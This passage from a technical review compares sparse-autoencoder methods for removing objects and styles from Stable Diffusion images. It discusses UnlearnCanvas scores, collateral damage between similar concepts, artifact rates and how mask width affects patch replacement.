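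SAEmnesia's multipliers average −6.6, against −21.25 for SAeUron, but its intervention may not be gentler. Both papers say that the average m normalizes the multiplier, yet the formula multiplies by m instead of dividing by it. A feature trained to respond strongly probably has a higher m, so a smaller multiplier γ can have an equally strong effect.

### What the threshold can and can't do

A good cat feature is inactive everywhere on a prompt about a waterfall, so it never passes the threshold. SAeUron also adds the SAE's reconstruction error back after each edit. The generator's activations for the waterfall prompt therefore stay exactly the same.

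TopK already provides much of this protection because it sets most features to zero. The threshold adds protection against weak, stray activations, but it is low. If a feature is active only for cats, and cats are one of 20 equally common objects, t is a twentieth of m.

The threshold also acts as an automatic mask, which the method recomputes at every denoising step. It limits the removal to places where the features detect a cat. In RIEBench, a laptop suppressed inside a fixed mask reappeared elsewhere in the picture. A threshold could suppress it there too, provided the features detect it.

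None of this helps with adding tiger stripes to an image of a classroom. The threshold depends on the stripe feature, which is missing from the image, so it is not met at any position and the edit adds nothing, like any proportional intervention.

To add styles, Cywiński and Deja dropped the threshold and used an absolute strength. With an empty prompt, they added the decoder directions of the chosen style features at every position and every step, which is a global intervention. Their examples, including Picasso and pastel, show the intended styles. They didn't score these images or try adding the style features with a prompt about something else.

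One could use a different feature for detection, for instance by finding the cat with a cat feature and adding the tiger texture there. The SAE's own activations would then replace the segmentation model in D-Scope. These removal studies don't try this.

### Three scores for removal

Both methods use a benchmark from Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*. It contains pictures of 20 objects in 60 artistic styles, of which the two SAE studies use 50. The benchmark comes with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on these pictures and with classifiers that recognize the objects and styles. After an object has been removed, the classifiers produce three scores:

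| Score | Name in the papers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Unlearning accuracy | How often the classifier fails to recognize the object when the prompt asks for it |
| Other objects | In-domain retain accuracy | How often it recognizes the right object on prompts for the other 19 |
| Styles | Cross-domain retain accuracy | How often it recognizes the right style on unrelated prompts |

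When the target is a style, the roles of objects and styles are reversed.

The removal score can mislead without the other two scores. ESD and UCE, which both change the generator's weights, each removed styles about 98 percent of the time. The classifier still recognized the other styles in 81 percent of images after ESD, but in only 60 percent after UCE.

A ruined picture also counts as a successful removal. When ESD removed an object, it often left textures that looked like waves or foliage, which the classifier labeled "sea" or "trees". The two retention scores can also miss damage, because they measure whether a picture still shows a dog, for example, but not how closely it matches the dog that the unedited model would have drawn.

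The table gives the percentages for removing objects. SalUn, a strong method that changes the weights, is there for comparison.

| Method | Removal | Other objects | Styles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEmnesia | 94.65 | 91.39 | 88.48 | 91.51 |
| SAeUron, reported by Cywiński and Deja | 78.82 | 95.47 | 95.58 | 89.96 |
| SAeUron, rerun for the SAEmnesia paper | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 82.29 |
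| SalUn | 86.91 | 96.35 | 99.59 | 94.28 |

The second row for SAeUron is a rerun with its published code and SAEs, and the SAEmnesia paper doesn't explain why it differs so much from the first. The rerun appears to use a stronger setting, since it shows more removal and more damage. SAEmnesia's average is 9.2 points higher than the rerun's but only 1.6 points higher than the original result's, so its advantage depends heavily on which SAeUron result it is compared with.

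When removing styles, SAeUron scored 95.80 on removal, 99.10 on preserving other styles and 99.40 on preserving objects, so a weak edit to one feature did very little damage. Removing objects took a much stronger edit and did more damage.

### Removing cats also removes dogs

A retention score of 95 percent suggests that each of the other objects suffers a little. In fact, most of them hardly suffer at all and a few disappear. Cywiński and Deja give the classifier's accuracy for every pair of objects. This is the part of their results with the worst damage:

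| Removed | Cats | Dogs | Rabbits | Fish | Frogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.6 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 99.6 | 97.8 |
| Dogs | 4.2 | 0.0 | 92.8 | 99.6 | 97.0 |
| Rabbits | 0.0 | 99.2 | 0.2 | 12.6 | 51.0 |
| Fish | 99.4 | 100.0 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| Frogs | 99.0 | 100.0 | 54.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 |

After the cat concept was removed, the model produced no recognizable dogs and almost no recognizable rabbits, but the average recognition rate over the other 19 objects was still 88 percent. A developer who checked only the average would miss this damage.

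For cats and dogs, the researchers traced the problem to feature 17704, which is active on the heads of both animals. The scoring method selects this feature for both animals during the first ten denoising steps. In later steps, it mostly selects features specific to one of them. The threshold doesn't help because the shared feature is active on dogs too.

The paper attributes such failures to similarity between objects. This explanation is convincing for cats and dogs but less so for fish and rabbits, which look little alike. In that case the features may represent something more general, such as an eye, but the paper doesn't examine that pair.

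Switching a feature on probably causes the same problem in reverse. If the best "cat" feature in the early steps represents animal heads in general, switching it on may well produce a dog.

Giving each concept its own feature didn't solve this. In the SAEmnesia version of this approach, cats and dogs still shared their most active feature at ten of the denoising steps, the same number as in SAeUron. The damage also increases as more objects are removed. After removing nine objects together, SAEmnesia averaged 60.9 percent across its two retention scores, compared with 48.4 percent for SAeUron.

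### Artifacts in the edited pictures

In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) measured how removing an object affects the image, which the benchmark doesn't cover. Steering methods did badly, including their own SAEmnesia.

They tested four SAEs. Three were for Stable Diffusion 1.5: SAeUron's, SAEmnesia's and G-SAE. G-SAE is another supervised design, which they adapted from language models. The fourth was Surkov and colleagues' SAE for the style block of SDXL Turbo.

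For each object, the researchers generated an image with and without the edit and recorded the activations wherever the SAE detected the object. They then counted how many individual values in the edited activations fell outside the distribution of the unedited ones, and did the same for the lengths of the activation vectors. The table shows the results at each method's median strength.

To count artifacts, they used a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, to label each picture good or bad. It was supposed to label a picture bad if it had a large gray, white or black blob that didn't match the surrounding style, was mostly one flat color, or showed a ghostly silhouette against a flat background.

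| SAE | Numbers outside the normal range | Vector lengths outside it | Pictures with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SDXL Turbo | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

Without any edit, the artifact rate was 2 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1 percent for SDXL Turbo.

SAEmnesia pushed as many values out of range as SAeUron did, even though its multipliers (γ) were smaller. This fits the suspicion that γ is a poor guide to how strong an edit is.

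Cassano and colleagues conclude that the out-of-distribution activations cause the artifacts. That is very plausible, but the table doesn't show a close relationship between the number of out-of-range activations and the artifact rate. The SDXL Turbo edit pushed three times as many activations out of range as SAeUron's did, but its artifact rate was only four points higher.

The automatic ratings also seem too kind to steering. On a subset of 150 pictures, 18 people judged the same question, and the majority verdicts differed a lot from the model's:

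| Pictures | Artifacts, by people | Artifacts, by Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| SAEmnesia steering | 90.7% | 39.5% |
| Patch replacement | 10.0% | 14.0% |

The human raters agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). They found artifacts in more than twice as many steered pictures as the model did, but none in the unedited pictures, some of which the model wrongly flagged. The human and model judgments give the same ranking, but the true artifact rate for SAEmnesia on the full benchmark is probably well above 49.8 percent.

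Concept removal can damage the targeted images even when general measures of the generator's quality hardly change. When SAEmnesia used one feature to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the number of exposed body parts that a detector found fell from 743 to 47. The generator's Fréchet Inception Distance rose only from 14.04 to 14.72, and its CLIP score fell only from 31.34 to 30.98, but Qwen2-VL found artifacts in 98 percent of the pictures that the edit was meant for. A developer might accept this damage for forbidden content, since nobody needs the picture, but it would make the method useless for editing.

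### Replacing patches, and how wide the mask should be

Cassano and colleagues' alternative uses the SAE only to find the object. Wherever a chosen feature exceeds the threshold, they replace the activation with a copy of another from the same image, picked at random from the positions where the object wasn't detected. The method therefore doesn't use a decoder direction and has no strength to tune.

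This cut the artifact rate to 16.3 percent with SAeUron's detections, 15.5 percent with SAEmnesia's, 22.5 percent with G-SAE's and 8 percent on SDXL Turbo. The benefit varied a lot between objects. With SAeUron's detections, the rate fell from 98.0 to 3.9 percent for birds, but only from 56.9 to 52.9 percent for dogs.

In a separate test, 26 people made 1,183 judgments comparing pairs of pictures. They preferred replacement in 75 percent and steering in 4 percent. In another 20 percent, they said both pictures were bad.

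The generator produced each replacement vector itself, but the vector is now in the wrong place, like a patch of sky in the middle of a lawn. This may be why artifacts remained more common than in unedited pictures. Copying from the nearest suitable position was worse at removing the object, even though such a copy might be expected to fit in better.

Replacement also did less harm to other prompts. On pictures of objects that were supposed to stay, the Fréchet distance fell from 50.56 with SAeUron's steering to 34.88 with replacement, and from 40.82 to 33.35 for SAEmnesia. Part of this gap may come from reconstruction error. Cassano and colleagues describe both steering methods as substituting the SAE's reconstruction for the original activation, without the error term that SAeUron is supposed to add back. SAeUron's SAE for objects leaves 18 percent of the variance unexplained, so such an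 edit would change pictures even where the threshold isn't reached.

Mask width made a large difference. The scores below are all for patch replacement, with each SAE used only as a detector. "Widened by 1" means also replacing the positions next to each detected one.

| Detector | Mask | Removal | Other objects | Styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | As detected | 49.12 | 95.57 | 97.95 |
| SAeUron | Widened by 1 | 85.37 | 81.14 | 86.55 |
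| SAeUron | Widened by 2 | 88.82 | 84.57 | 84.01 |
| SAEmnesia | As detected | 77.84 | 95.73 | 99.28 |
| SAEmnesia | Widened by 1 | 91.37 | 91.92 | 97.97 |
| SAEmnesia | Widened by 2 | 93.92 | 85.16 | 96.02 |
| G-SAE | As detected | 93.33 | 95.39 | 96.95 |
| G-SAE | Widened by 1 | 94.02 | 96.11 | 95.87 |
| G-SAE | Widened by 2 | 91.72 | 84.61 | 97.01 |

With SAeUron's detections, expanding the mask by one position in each direction raised removal from 49.12 to 85.37 percent but lowered style retention from 97.95 to 86.55 percent. Cassano and colleagues say removal improves because information about an object extends into neighboring positions. If the mask covers only the positions where a cat is detected, later layers can presumably reconstruct the cat from the information left around them.

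The loss probably comes from false detections. The retention scores come from prompts that don't ask for the removed object, so any detection there is a mistake. Widening the mask by one position on every side can increase a single stray detection from 1 position to 9, while a solid 6 by 6 block grows only from 36 to 64, so scattered errors grow proportionally far more than correct detections. G-SAE's scores barely changed when the mask grew by one position, which suggests that its detections were already cleaner and more complete.

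### Are features only good for detection?

Cassano and colleagues take their results as evidence of a gap between detecting a concept and intervening on it. They write that sparse features "are not inherently suitable as control knobs". Their results support this well for removal with large negative multipliers, but less well for steering in general.

The edit strengths came from a search for values that removed the concept well. None of the three benchmark scores penalizes a gray blob where the horse used to be, so the search did little to rule out strengths that produce one. Weaker edits looked better but left the object in place, so the damage does not seem to be only a result of careless tuning. For its example pictures, the SAEmnesia paper used γ = −1 and applied the edit only in the last 25 denoising steps, "to reduce artifacts", but for the benchmark it applied the edit at every step.

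A large negative feature value, such as −40, also corresponds to nothing in the training data, because these SAEs learn to describe activations as sums of features with values of zero or more. A moderate positive value, such as 2, is normal. Normal activations in these tests had a length of around 100, and some steered ones reached 1,000, so the added vector must have been at least nine times as long as a normal activation. In D-Scope, the strongest additions were 1.5 times as long as a typical activation, and one a tenth as long was enough to turn a dress red.

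The SDXL Turbo result deserves particular caution. The removal score was 13.92 percent, which Cassano and colleagues compare with 0 percent for no edit. But the classifier recognized the objects that were supposed to stay in 85.55 percent of images, so it missed them in 14.45 percent, slightly more often than it missed the removed object. By these scores, the edit had no specific effect on its target, although it left artifacts in 61 percent of the images. The classifiers were trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the SAEmnesia paper warns that they don't suit SDXL Turbo.

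Patch replacement did no better there, at 14.41 percent, so out-of-range activations can't be the only reason for the failure. The choice of block is a likelier one. The edits were in up.0.1, which mostly adds color and texture after other blocks have settled what the objects are. Baker, as described above, removed objects from the same model much more successfully. (The formula that Cassano and colleagues print for this edit subtracts a negative multiple of the feature, which would add it. This is presumably a slip in the notation, since they give the same formula for G-SAE, which did remove objects.)

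Additions have worked in several of the other studies. D-Scope's single features achieved most of the gain of a dense direction inside a mask, and SAeUron's own style features produced their styles from an empty prompt. But those studies didn't count artifacts or check how many activations left the normal range. Similarity scores, like removal scores, can rise even as part of the dress turns into a smear. We can therefore only infer whether Cassano and colleagues' finding applies to moderate additions. Running their two checks on D-Scope's edits at each of its ten strengths would show the strength at which damage begins.
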